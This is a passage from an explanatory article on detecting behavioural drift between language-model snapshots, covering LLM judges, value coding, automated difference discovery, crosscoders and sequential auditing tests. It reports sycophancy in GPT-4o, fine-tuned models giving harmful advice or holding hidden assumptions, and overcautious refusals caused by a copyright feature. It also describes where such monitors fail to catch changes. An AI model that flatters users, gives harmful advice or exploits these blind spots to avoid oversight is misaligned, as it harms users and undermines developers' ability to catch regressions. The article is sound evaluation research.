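The most effective inexpensive correction in Soumik's comparison was to present each pair in both orders, with a list of criteria to score and step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. On 400 pairs with human verdicts, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT‑4o were too small to distinguish from chance. With Flash, each pair cost about a tenth of a cent, so the 105 pairs in the flattery example would cost around ten cents.

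Reversing the order of the replies removes only position bias, because a reply keeps its length and formatting in either position. When the question is about tone or values, the analyst can strip the formatting from both replies. To check for length bias, the analyst can compare the win rate among pairs of similar length with the overall win rate. The analyst can also test the judge by asking it which flatters more, an older reply or a padded or reformatted copy of it, when the correct answer is "neither".

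A model judge's agreement with people has to be checked separately for each trait. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three authors and a model judge labelled the same outputs. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and each author was 0.90 to 0.93 on whether the final answer was sycophantic, but 0.28 to 0.48 on how the reasoning had drifted. The authors agreed with one another no better on how the reasoning had drifted (0.35 to 0.46), so the category itself was probably unclear.

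Low agreement among people also limits how well a judge can score against their labels. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), five people labelled 300 replies, with three people labelling each reply. GPT‑4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 75.2% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) explains how a model can agree with people more than they agree among themselves. If the model is right 93% of the time, each person is right 84% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model agrees with a person in about 79% of cases and two people agree in about 73%.

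The sample for this check should exclude any replies used in writing the judge's instructions. In *FIGS* (2026), a Gemini judge's sycophancy scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, exactly matched the human scores for 78.0% of a validation set but only 59.1% of a held-out set. Part of the drop may come from the human labels, because three people labelled the validation set and only one labelled the held-out set.

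If the judge rates single replies instead of pairs, the analyst can correct the reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of flattering replies that it recognises) and its specificity (the share of neutral replies that it leaves alone), both estimated from replies that people have also labelled. The standard correction is

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

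The error-prone rater from the beginning has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and reports flattery in 13.5% and 20.5% of replies. The formula gives 0.035/0.7 = 5% and 0.105/0.7 = 15%, which are the true rates. The formula doesn't restore the lost precision, and the confidence interval must also allow for the error in estimating sensitivity and specificity.

The correction can create an apparent change if the judge makes different mistakes on the two snapshots. Suppose flattery stays at 5%, but the newer snapshot writes in a friendlier manner, so the judge wrongly reports flattery in 15% of its neutral replies, compared with 10% for the older snapshot. The reported rate rises from 13.5% to 18.25%, and correcting both rates with the older snapshot's specificity gives a rise from 5% to nearly 12%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says researchers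 should justify any calibration they share between models, and warns that in close comparisons even a modest leftover bias can make the estimated difference point in the wrong direction. To compare two snapshots, people should label a sample of replies from each.

### Keeping the judge fixed

A change of judge can be mistaken for a change in the model. Without special instructions, the Gemini 2.5 models in Keough's study averaged 0.74 points higher on the sycophancy scale than the Gemini 2.0 models. A second judge, DeepSeek V3, rated 582 replies an average of 0.34 points lower than the Gemini judge did. Switching judges between the two generations could therefore have thrown off the measured rise by nearly half.

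Such a switch may even have happened without anyone noticing. Keough's software moved permanently to another Gemini model, with reasoning turned off, if the primary judge's quota ran out, and one of the scripts named a third model as the judge. The records don't show which judge scored which reply. Keough searched the scores for a sudden jump and found none, but calls this weak evidence. (The human check was weak as well: the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person from the same circle.)

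An analyst can guard against changes in the judge by recording its exact version, instructions and settings with every verdict, and by keeping all the replies. When the provider withdraws the judge, the analyst can use its successor to judge the old replies again. Judging replies in pairs offers some protection, because both replies go to the same judge in the same request. But win rates from comparisons made months apart are comparable only if the judge stayed the same or the analyst reruns the earlier comparison with the new judge.

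### Values as named traits

To measure values this way, the analyst has to name them. In the example of the colleague who pads his expenses, the question could be "Which reply gives more weight to following the rules than to loyalty?" Prompts that force a choice between values show differences most clearly. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put more than 300,000 such scenarios to twelve models and found systematic differences between model families in which values their replies put first.

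An alternative is to code each reply for the values it expresses, which doesn't require a list of values in advance. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model arrives at a reply. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for values that the assistant endorsed, introduced, or implied by the way it redirected a request. If a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role counts as "personal agency", and advice to learn new skills counts as "professional growth". A coding prompt in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) contains much the same instructions, plus one for the judge to write "none" when no value is clear.

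Huang and colleagues extracted 3,307 values from 308,210 subjective conversations that users had with Claude in February 2025. Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. The most common values were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%), which reveal little about what a model does when considerations conflict. Many others depended heavily on the task. For instance, "healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, so it would become more common if more users asked for such advice, even if the model stayed the same.

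Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tries to allow for this. Anthropic took 309,815 conversations in equal numbers from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, labelled which of 339 values were present in each, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. It then combined values that tend to occur together into four axes, including deference against caution. Two of the others, warmth against rigor and depth against brevity, largely concern tone and style.

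Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution, a shift of 0.33. If conversations were normally distributed along this axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would lie further towards caution than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time. Opus 4.7 also moved 0.31 standard deviations from brevity towards depth. It warned of risks without being asked and criticised users' work more openly. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with those between conversations.

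The four axes together account for only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, so they could miss a change in a rarer value. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the labels came from Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. Anthropic takes some confidence from the profiles matching what staff and users say about the models. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, since the profiles match Anthropic's own descriptions. The three models also answered different users, and adjusting for task and topic can't fully replace giving each model the same prompts.

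In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved checkpoints while training small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They asked each checkpoint the same 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT‑4o estimated the probability that a reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of them checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

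Most of the change came early, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly reached its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 0.15.

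Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, usually changes values very little, but their own figures are more mixed. With one of the three algorithms they tried, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca had moved the stance on immigration. They suggest that values usually change little because the preferred and rejected replies in common preference datasets mostly express similar values and differ in length, tone or style. This explanation is still plausible, and when they made artificial pairs with opposite stances, another algorithm raised support on immigration by 0.53. An update based on ordinary preference data may therefore change tone more readily than values, though these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

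Averaging stances over a topic, like pooling, can hide opposite changes on different questions, so the analyst should compare stances question by question.

### What a pair cannot show

Judging covers only the traits that someone thought to ask about. Automatic methods can suggest traits, but the judge still assesses one trait at a time.

Judging pairs of replies also misses a loss of variety. When an update reduces five equally friendly openings to one, as in the earlier example, a judge comparing friendliness calls every pair a tie. Bhatia and colleagues cite earlier studies that link preference training to less variety in both words and ideas, so this loss is likely in real updates.

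Dima and colleagues print three example reviews that Llama 3 70B wrote with three different system prompts. All three praise the same invented novel, *The Whispering Walls* by Emilia Grey, though the researchers may have picked them because they share it. A judge comparing any two of these reviews on warmth or praise would have no reason to mention that the model had invented the same book both times.

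To measure variety, the analyst can give the judge two replies from the same snapshot to the same prompt and ask whether they open the same way or make the same main point. The judge then measures similarity, as the kernel does in MMD, using a criterion that anyone can read and dispute.

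## Finding differences that nobody named in advance

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that GPT‑4o had changed but didn't name sycophancy, so they had no trait for a judge to assess. A language model can suggest traits by reading both snapshots' replies to the same prompts and describing how they differ. The analyst then tests each suggested trait the same way as one named in advance.

### Proposing and testing

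Published methods vary in detail, but a sound version has these steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a discovery set and a test set, and collect a reply to each prompt from both snapshots.
2. Have a language model, the proposer, read the discovery prompts with both replies and list differences, such as "the newer snapshot praises the user more".
3. Group similar proposals and write one description for each group.
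4. For each test prompt, ask a judge that doesn't know the source of the replies which one fits the description better, or whether neither does.
5. Keep the descriptions that point to the right snapshot more often than chance would explain.

In the flattery example, a batch of 20 pairs of replies would contain about three pairs in which only the newer reply flatters and about one in which only the older reply does. A proposer could notice that difference, but in about a fifth of such batches flattery would be no more common in the newer replies, so the proposer might miss the change or get its direction wrong.

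Proposals need testing on new prompts because the proposer picks whatever stands out in the replies it reads, and some traits stand out by chance. Suppose 50 unrelated traits each have a true rate of 10% in both snapshots. With 100 replies from each snapshot, the largest of the 50 gaps will average more than ten percentage points. Testing that trait on the same replies would find the same gap, while on new prompts the gap would average zero. A real difference chosen for its size is also likely to shrink on new prompts, as in Kaplan's study. The analyst can't correct for this by counting the comparisons, because nobody knows how many traits the proposer considered before writing down a few.

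Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often untested proposals are wrong. They had language models search for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, and tried to replicate each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. They estimate that when the searching model decided for itself what it had found, 40% to nearly 100% of its claims were false, depending on the search method. Setting aside half of the queries for a fresh test brought this share close to the 10% target, but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Each search covered a single model, so the figures may differ for pairs of snapshots.

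The test also has to allow for the number of descriptions. A common choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false descriptions among those accepted. It uses p‑values, where a p‑value is the probability of a result at least as strong if nothing had changed. The analyst sorts the m p‑values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

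$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first k descriptions. With 40 descriptions, a limit q of 5% and ten acceptances, the weakest accepted p‑value can be as high as 0.0125. Dividing the 5% equally among the 40 tests would require 0.00125.

Ordinary p‑values stop being valid if the analyst keeps collecting replies until a result looks good. Madras and colleagues therefore use e‑values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when nothing has changed. Multiplying the e‑values from successive batches preserves this property, so the analyst can gather more evidence about a promising description. One of their conversions turns a p‑value of 0.01 into an e‑value of 5, so two such batches give 25. They found more true patterns with this approach than with simpler methods under the same limit on false ones.

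### Confirmed descriptions

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) apply held-out testing to pairs of models. They group related prompts and show a proposer 20 pairs of replies from one group. A judge then uses the proposer's description to guess, with a score from 0 to 100, which model wrote each reply to other prompts in that group.

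One experiment checked whether the method finds real changes by using system prompts to give 36 different personas to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with four runs per persona. In every run, at least one confirmed description matched the assigned persona. Another experiment compared a Llama 2 model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions passed the test, so the method reported no false differences there.

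The personas were easy to detect because the instruction applied to every reply. In the flattery example, even a perfect description has an AUC of only 0.55, because most replies from both snapshots are neutral. The weakest descriptions that passed in Pope and colleagues' comparisons of real models had average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62. With the same number of test replies, their procedure could easily have rejected a correct description of the rise in flattery.

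A description can also pass when only part of it is true. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts stored in the weights of a Llama 3 model, including one whose answer was Tirana, the capital of Albania. According to one confirmed description, the original model mostly presents people as entertainers, while the edited one recasts them as political figures, often with links to the USSR or Albania. The judge could have identified the edited model from the mentions of Albania alone. Pope and colleagues caution that a confirmed description can still contain inaccurate clauses, so an analyst who cares about a particular clause should test it separately.

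### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which later methods build on, defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. It searches for vibes in a fixed number of rounds, usually three, looking each time for ones that the earlier rounds missed.

In each round, GPT‑4o reads 20 prompts with both models' replies, usually five at a time, and lists axes on which the replies differ. The software groups similar axes by their embeddings, and GPT‑4o merges them into about ten.

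VibeCheck uses two cheaper models, GPT‑4o mini and Llama 3 70B, as judges to compare each pair of replies on each axis. The score is 1 if model A's reply is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the replies are equal or the axis doesn't apply. A verdict that changes with the order of the replies also counts as 0. VibeCheck drops an axis if the agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, is below 0.2.

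**Separability.** The software averages the two judges' scores for each pair and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1, which gives s. The separability of the axis over n pairs is

$$\text{separability}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i$$

In the flattery example, perfect judges would give a separability of 0.1425 − 0.0425 = 0.10. VibeCheck drops axes whose absolute separability is less than 0.05. It would therefore keep the flattery axis, but it would drop the axis if flattery rose only from 5% to 9%, however many replies the analyst collected.

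**Iteration.** A logistic regression uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which model wrote each reply. GPT‑4o then reads pairs that the regression got wrong and looks for axes not yet on the list. If flattery were the only axis, the regression would get 45% of pairs wrong, and in nine out of ten of those the replies would match on flattery. The next round would therefore focus on other changes, which addresses the problem of a classifier that learns one easy cue and ignores the rest.

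Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT‑4 and Claude 3 Opus, using conversations from Chatbot Arena. On held-out pairs, the axes from three rounds identified which reply was Llama's with 80% accuracy, up from 69% after one round. A list of ten common traits that GPT‑4o wrote without seeing any replies reached 72%. The axes found included Llama's humour, heavier use of bold and italics, and less frequent comments on ethics.

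The axes predicted users' preferred replies with 61% accuracy, but the ready-made list did equally well. Reading the replies therefore helped describe how the models differed, but not explain what users liked.

Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on answers written by ChatGPT and by people, for which human annotators had already listed the main differences. It found most of them but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts and that it keeps strictly to the question, while people move on to related subjects. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that it missed these because of a weakness in GPT‑4o, which proposed the differences. The first omission is unsurprising, because a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell an invented fact from a real one. The judges had similar trouble. When asked which of two answers was more accurate, GPT‑4o mini chose one from Llama that had a parabola opening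 the wrong way.

The results can also change between runs, so an analyst should run the search several times. When a described difference can be counted, a short program tests it better than a judge does. Of the ten main axes in the Llama comparison, the judges agreed least on the use of personal pronouns (kappa 0.32), which software can count almost perfectly.

### Counting interpretable features

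A proposer reports only what it notices. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead check every reply for tens of thousands of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's hidden state x into a long list of feature strengths a, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

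Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training determines the matrices W and the offsets b. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. As a result, many features each come to respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs.

A separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the replies from both snapshots, so this method doesn't need access to the snapshots' own hidden states. The software records the highest strength each feature reaches anywhere in a reply. A ten-token compliment therefore counts fully even in a long reply, whereas mean pooling would dilute it. The software then calculates the share of each snapshot's replies in which each feature is active and subtracts one share from the other. A feature that responded only to flattering openings would be active in 5% of one snapshot's replies and 15% of the other's. Finally, a language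 model uses examples to label the features with the largest gaps and turns the labels into descriptions for a judge to check.

Jiang and colleagues applied this to five OpenAI models, from GPT‑3.5 Turbo to GPT‑5, using 1,000 chat prompts. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mentioned trade-offs, and from GPT‑4.1 onwards the models began offering personalised follow-ups. In other comparisons, descriptions based on feature counts captured larger differences between models than descriptions from proposers did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The cost is lower partly because the reader processes each model's replies only once and the results can be reused.

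The method can miss a change if no feature corresponds to it. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which only 61,521 have labels. They suggest this may be because its developer, Goodfire, removed many harmful features. If so, the method could be least sensitive to changes in harmful behavior, which are among the most important to detect.

### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues scored a description by how much more often its trait appeared in one model's replies than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues argue that this combines two things that an analyst should keep apart. Among n test pairs, let C be the number in which the judge picks the model that the description names and W the number in which it picks the other model. In the remaining pairs the judge answers "neither". Then

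$$\text{frequency}=\frac{C+W}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+W}$$

and the combined score is

$$\frac{C-W}{n}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

Very different changes can have the same combined score. The first and last rows below are Kempf and colleagues' own illustration.

| Change | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait that only one model ever shows | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
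| The rise in flattery from 5% to 15% | 18.5% | 77% | 0.10 |
| A trait that applies to every pair but barely favours one model | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |

The combined score correctly gives the ten-point rise in flattery, but it doesn't show whether a behaviour is new or was already common, or how much the result depends on the judge. A slight bias in the judge could produce the last row but is very unlikely to produce the first.

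### Three comparisons by Kempf and colleagues

Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same replies, using 1,000 WildChat prompts for discovery and 500 others for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both proposer and judge. Their proposer lists the differences between the replies in every pair, and the software groups these differences without regard to which model they point to. It discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. Flattery would pass at 77%, but a behaviour that rose from 10% to 15% of replies would reach only about 61%, so the software would discard it.

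They also improved the feature method by giving the reader each prompt along with the reply. A reply such as "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

The first comparison was between Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such fine-tuning can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The last was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The table gives some of the descriptions the two methods produced.

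| What the changed or later model does more | Found by | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Proposer | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen: gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified | Features | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Qwen: gives much shorter replies | Proposer | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen: states invented or unsupported facts | Proposer | 39.1% | 71.3% |
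| Gemini: uses tables to organise information | Proposer | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini: uses the pipe and hyphen characters of table markup | Features | 9.2% | 95.7% |
| Gemini: uses headings and distinct sections | Proposer | 87.4% | 70.0% |

The combined score is misleading because it is low for any rare change, however serious. The judge found harmful advice in 17 of the 500 test pairs and attributed it to the fine-tuned copy every time, which gives a combined score of 0.034. Shorter replies score 0.73, although hardly anyone would consider brevity the more serious change. How often a change is found also depends on how it is described. The feature method's description of bad advice was broader and applied five times as often.

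Kempf and colleagues used a program to check the descriptions for Gemini. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, as mentioned earlier, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The 13-point rise in tables is close to the judge's 11.4%, which suggests that the judge's frequencies can be realistic for a trait this visible. Not all the descriptions were this reliable. The proposer's descriptions averaged 63.4% accuracy for Gemini, compared with 72.3% for the feature method.

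The remaining comparison was between Gemma 2 9B and a copy fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both instead detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive replies.

Kempf and colleagues then looked for the cause. The copy did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding. However, only 57 of the 1,000 discovery prompts were well suited to revealing this behaviour, so it was heavily diluted. Even on those 57, with 200 replies per prompt from each model, fewer than 7% of replies assumed a female user, and the two models did not differ significantly. A larger search with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result, so there was almost no difference for any method to find on these everyday prompts. The judge was also inconsistent. It treated "especially for women" as an assumption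 about the user in one reply but not in a nearly identical one.

### Naming tone, formatting and values

The proposer is usually better at naming tone. It described the stable Gemini version as conversational and narrative-driven, a pattern that is hard to recognise from separate features. When Jiang and colleagues had one model answer the same questions in different tones, their features did respond, but the labels were sometimes indirect. One of the top features for an "organized" tone was about transitions between questions and answers in educational text.

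The feature method is more precise than the proposer about formatting. It identified the exact characters that had become more common and explicitly showed the increase in mathematical notation, which was only implicit in the proposer's output.

The evidence on changes in values is weaker. With Qwen, the proposer clearly identified the harmful advice, while one of the feature method's descriptions linked that advice to more frequent use of connecting words such as "as" and "or". This favours the proposer, but harmful advice is a blatant case. Neither method has been shown to detect a subtler change, such as replies that favour rules over loyalty slightly more than before.

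Token probabilities did not help much with naming differences. Kempf and colleagues found the positions where the two Gemini versions differed most, relative to how uncertain each was, and sampled 20 continuations from each version. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether a heading used heading markup or bold type.

### Comparing features inside the models

If the weights of both snapshots are available, the analyst can look for differences in their hidden states as well as in their replies. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for two models. It processes the hidden states of both models on the same text and learns, for each feature i, one direction in each model, here d_i^P and d_i^Q. The relative length of these directions shows which model uses the feature:

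$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^P\|}{\|d_i^P\|+\|d_i^Q\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to P, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to Q.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because those help reconstruct both models' states. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve some features for each model. In a simulation with known differences, this recovered more of the features unique to one model but also produced more false alarms.

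The main advantage over reading replies is that an analyst can test whether a feature causes a behaviour by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes. In OpenAI's open model GPT‑OSS‑20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and weakening it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up.

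An internal feature might also reveal a tendency that the collected replies hardly show. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about gender.

The method is still better for finding candidate differences to check than for producing a finished list. Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders assigned to one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. A feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in Qwen3 8B in every run, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama 3.1 8B in only four of five.

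Those experiments compared models from different families. Two snapshots are more like a model and its fine-tuned copy. Earlier studies have used crosscoders successfully on such pairs, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can perform poorly on them. They suggest that comparing internal features could have revealed GPT‑4o's sycophancy before release, but did not test this.

### Differences that the list leaves out

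Controlling the false discovery rate limits false descriptions on the list, but a method can still miss real differences. Kempf and colleagues' measures of frequency and accuracy also apply only to differences that a method has found.

Rare behaviour may never reach the proposer. The harmful advice in the Qwen comparison appeared in 3.4% of test pairs, so a VibeCheck round of 20 pairs would have had a 50% chance of including any example of it. If a behaviour occurs in one newer reply in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no examples, and a single example would probably be too few to form a group.

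An empty list doesn't show that two snapshots behave the same, because the prompts may have failed to bring out their differences. The model trained to forget Harry Potter showed no confirmed differences on prompts about personality and values. But when prompts asked it to continue sentences about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 proposed differences were confirmed, mostly about incomplete or incorrect answers.

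An analyst can get some idea of whether the list of confirmed traits is incomplete by training a classifier on the replies themselves and comparing it with a regression that uses only those traits. If the regression correctly identifies the newer reply in 70% of test pairs and the classifier does so in 85%, the list leaves out something that separates the snapshots. If they score the same, the list may still be incomplete, because the classifier may have missed the same differences.

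Running the whole search many times with a planted ten-point rise in flattery shows how often the search detects that change, but not how often it would detect others. A small total variation distance between the two snapshots' distributions of whole replies would limit how much the frequency of any trait could have changed, including traits nobody named. For most real updates, though, the distance is probably too large to rule out much.

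## Setting a tolerance and following a series of snapshots

Retraining a model changes it, so the analyst knows that the two snapshots differ before collecting any replies. A test for exact equality can only confirm this, given enough replies. With hundreds of thousands of replies, it will flag even the rise in flattery from 5% to 5.1% mentioned earlier, but with 30 replies per snapshot it will usually miss a rise from 5% to 15%. The result therefore depends as much on the number of replies as on how much the update changed the model. It is more useful to flag a difference only when it exceeds a tolerance, which is the largest difference the analyst has decided to accept.

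### An interval for the size of the difference

For a trait that the analyst can count, with n independent replies from each snapshot, an approximate interval for the change in its rate is

$$(\hat q-\hat p)\ \pm\ z\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}$$

where the hats mark observed rates. With z = 1.645 this is a 90% interval, and each of its ends works as a one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose that 10 of 200 older replies flatter and that the tolerance is five percentage points in either direction.

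| Newer replies that flatter | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 200 | 1 point | −2.7 to 4.7 | within tolerance |
| 18 of 200 | 4 points | −0.2 to 8.2 | undecided |
| 30 of 200 | 10 points | 5.1 to 14.9 | beyond tolerance |

The data in the middle row are compatible with a rise of eight points, but an equality test wouldn't reject the hypothesis of no change, and many readers would take that as evidence that nothing had changed. The remedy is to collect more replies. When there are several replies per prompt, or the measure is a distance, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts.

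Kaplan reports null results this way, as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on three-quarters harmful advice was within 3 points of its comparison copy on the questions about resources. For Llama models trained on correct advice, 30 questions were too few to rule out a change of 5 points, so those tests only detected no change. For planning, Kaplan gives the smallest change that a two-sided 5% test detects 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier models. A tolerance much smaller than the detectable change is hard to enforce without more questions.

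Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but had not chosen that figure before measuring. An analyst who picks the tolerance after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the update passes.

### Where the tolerance comes from

Same-snapshot controls set the lower limit for the tolerance. Basing the alarm on the interval already allows for sampling noise, but not for variation that more replies wouldn't remove. In Kaplan's study, for example, such variation between server instances was about 3 points, so a tolerance of 2 points would be too small.

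An analyst can base the tolerance on past updates by computing the same measure, on the same prompts, for earlier pairs of snapshots whose differences nobody regretted. It's worth waiting a few months before counting an update among these. OpenAI at first accepted the April 2025 version of GPT‑4o, which was sycophantic, and a tolerance based on that decision would let the next sycophantic update through. The largest measured difference is also likely to overstate the true one, because choosing the largest favors measurements that noise has inflated.

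To tie the tolerance to what readers notice, the analyst plants flattery in replies at several doses and asks people at which dose they would object. The value of the measure just below that dose becomes the tolerance. This is the only sensible way to set a tolerance for MMD or MAUVE, because their values mean little by themselves. Their values can also change out of proportion to the planted change. With the kernel that matches flattering openings, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with such openings gives an MMD of 0.02, and a rise of five points gives 0.005, so halving the accepted rise means dividing the tolerance by four.

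I expect tolerances to differ a lot between traits. A developer might accept a ten-point rise in the use of tables but not a rise of a tenth of a point in dangerous advice. If the update was meant to reduce flattery, only a rise in flattery should trigger the alarm.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, applies a similar approach to coarse outcomes such as answering, abstaining or passing a request to a person. It measures the share of requests for which the outcome differs between successive versions. It treats a nonzero share as a reason to inspect those requests, since the change may be an improvement. It also recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. When replies are sampled, though, the share isn't zero even for an unchanged snapshot. In the flattery example, two replies from the older snapshot differ on flattery 9.5% of the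 time, and a reply from the older snapshot differs from one from the newer snapshot 18.5% of the time, so the 18.5% should be compared with 9.5% rather than with zero.

### Betting on the scores

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build the tolerance into a test that the analyst can stop at any moment. It imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on which snapshot a score came from:

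1. Put the next prompt to both snapshots and have a program score each reply from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the older reply's score b and the newer one's b′.
2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier rounds, gives each score a value strictly between −½ and ½. High values mean that the score looks like the older snapshot's.
3. Multiply the wealth by the betting score S, in which ε is the tolerance:

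$$S=\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

4. Raise the alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new scores and continue.

The distance that ε refers to is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If φ could be any function between −½ and ½, this would be the TV between the two distributions of scores. When the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, then limits the risk over the whole run:

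$$\Pr\big(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha\big)\le\alpha$$

Here are three rounds for the flattery example. The program scores flattering replies 1 and neutral ones 0, and the tolerance is 0.01, so e^ε is about 1.010. The network gives neutral replies +0.2 and flattering ones −0.2. (It would normally adjust these values after every round.)

| Round | Older reply | Newer reply | Betting score | Wealth |
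|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral | flattering | 1.4/1.010 = 1.386 | 1.39 |
| 2 | neutral | neutral | 1/1.010 = 0.990 | 1.37 |
| 3 | flattering | neutral | 0.6/1.010 = 0.594 | 0.82 |

One win and one loss together leave the gambler poorer. But because flattery has tripled, rounds like the first are more than three times as common as rounds like the third. With these bets, the gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 185 rounds. With a tolerance of zero, it would take about 115.

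The discount is harsher than it looks because it applies in every round, including the 81.5% in which the two replies match. With the best possible bets, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by 0.0285 per round before the discount. Any tolerance above 0.0285 therefore makes the wealth shrink in the long run, and the alarm will probably never go off, even though the true distance is 0.10. Richter and colleagues' guarantee of eventual detection depends on the winnings outgrowing the discount, which they don't at these tolerances. The analyst should run the whole test on planted changes to find out which ones a given ε lets through.

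### What the test detected

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training of three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They compared each checkpoint with its original, using a public toxicity scorer and prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original.

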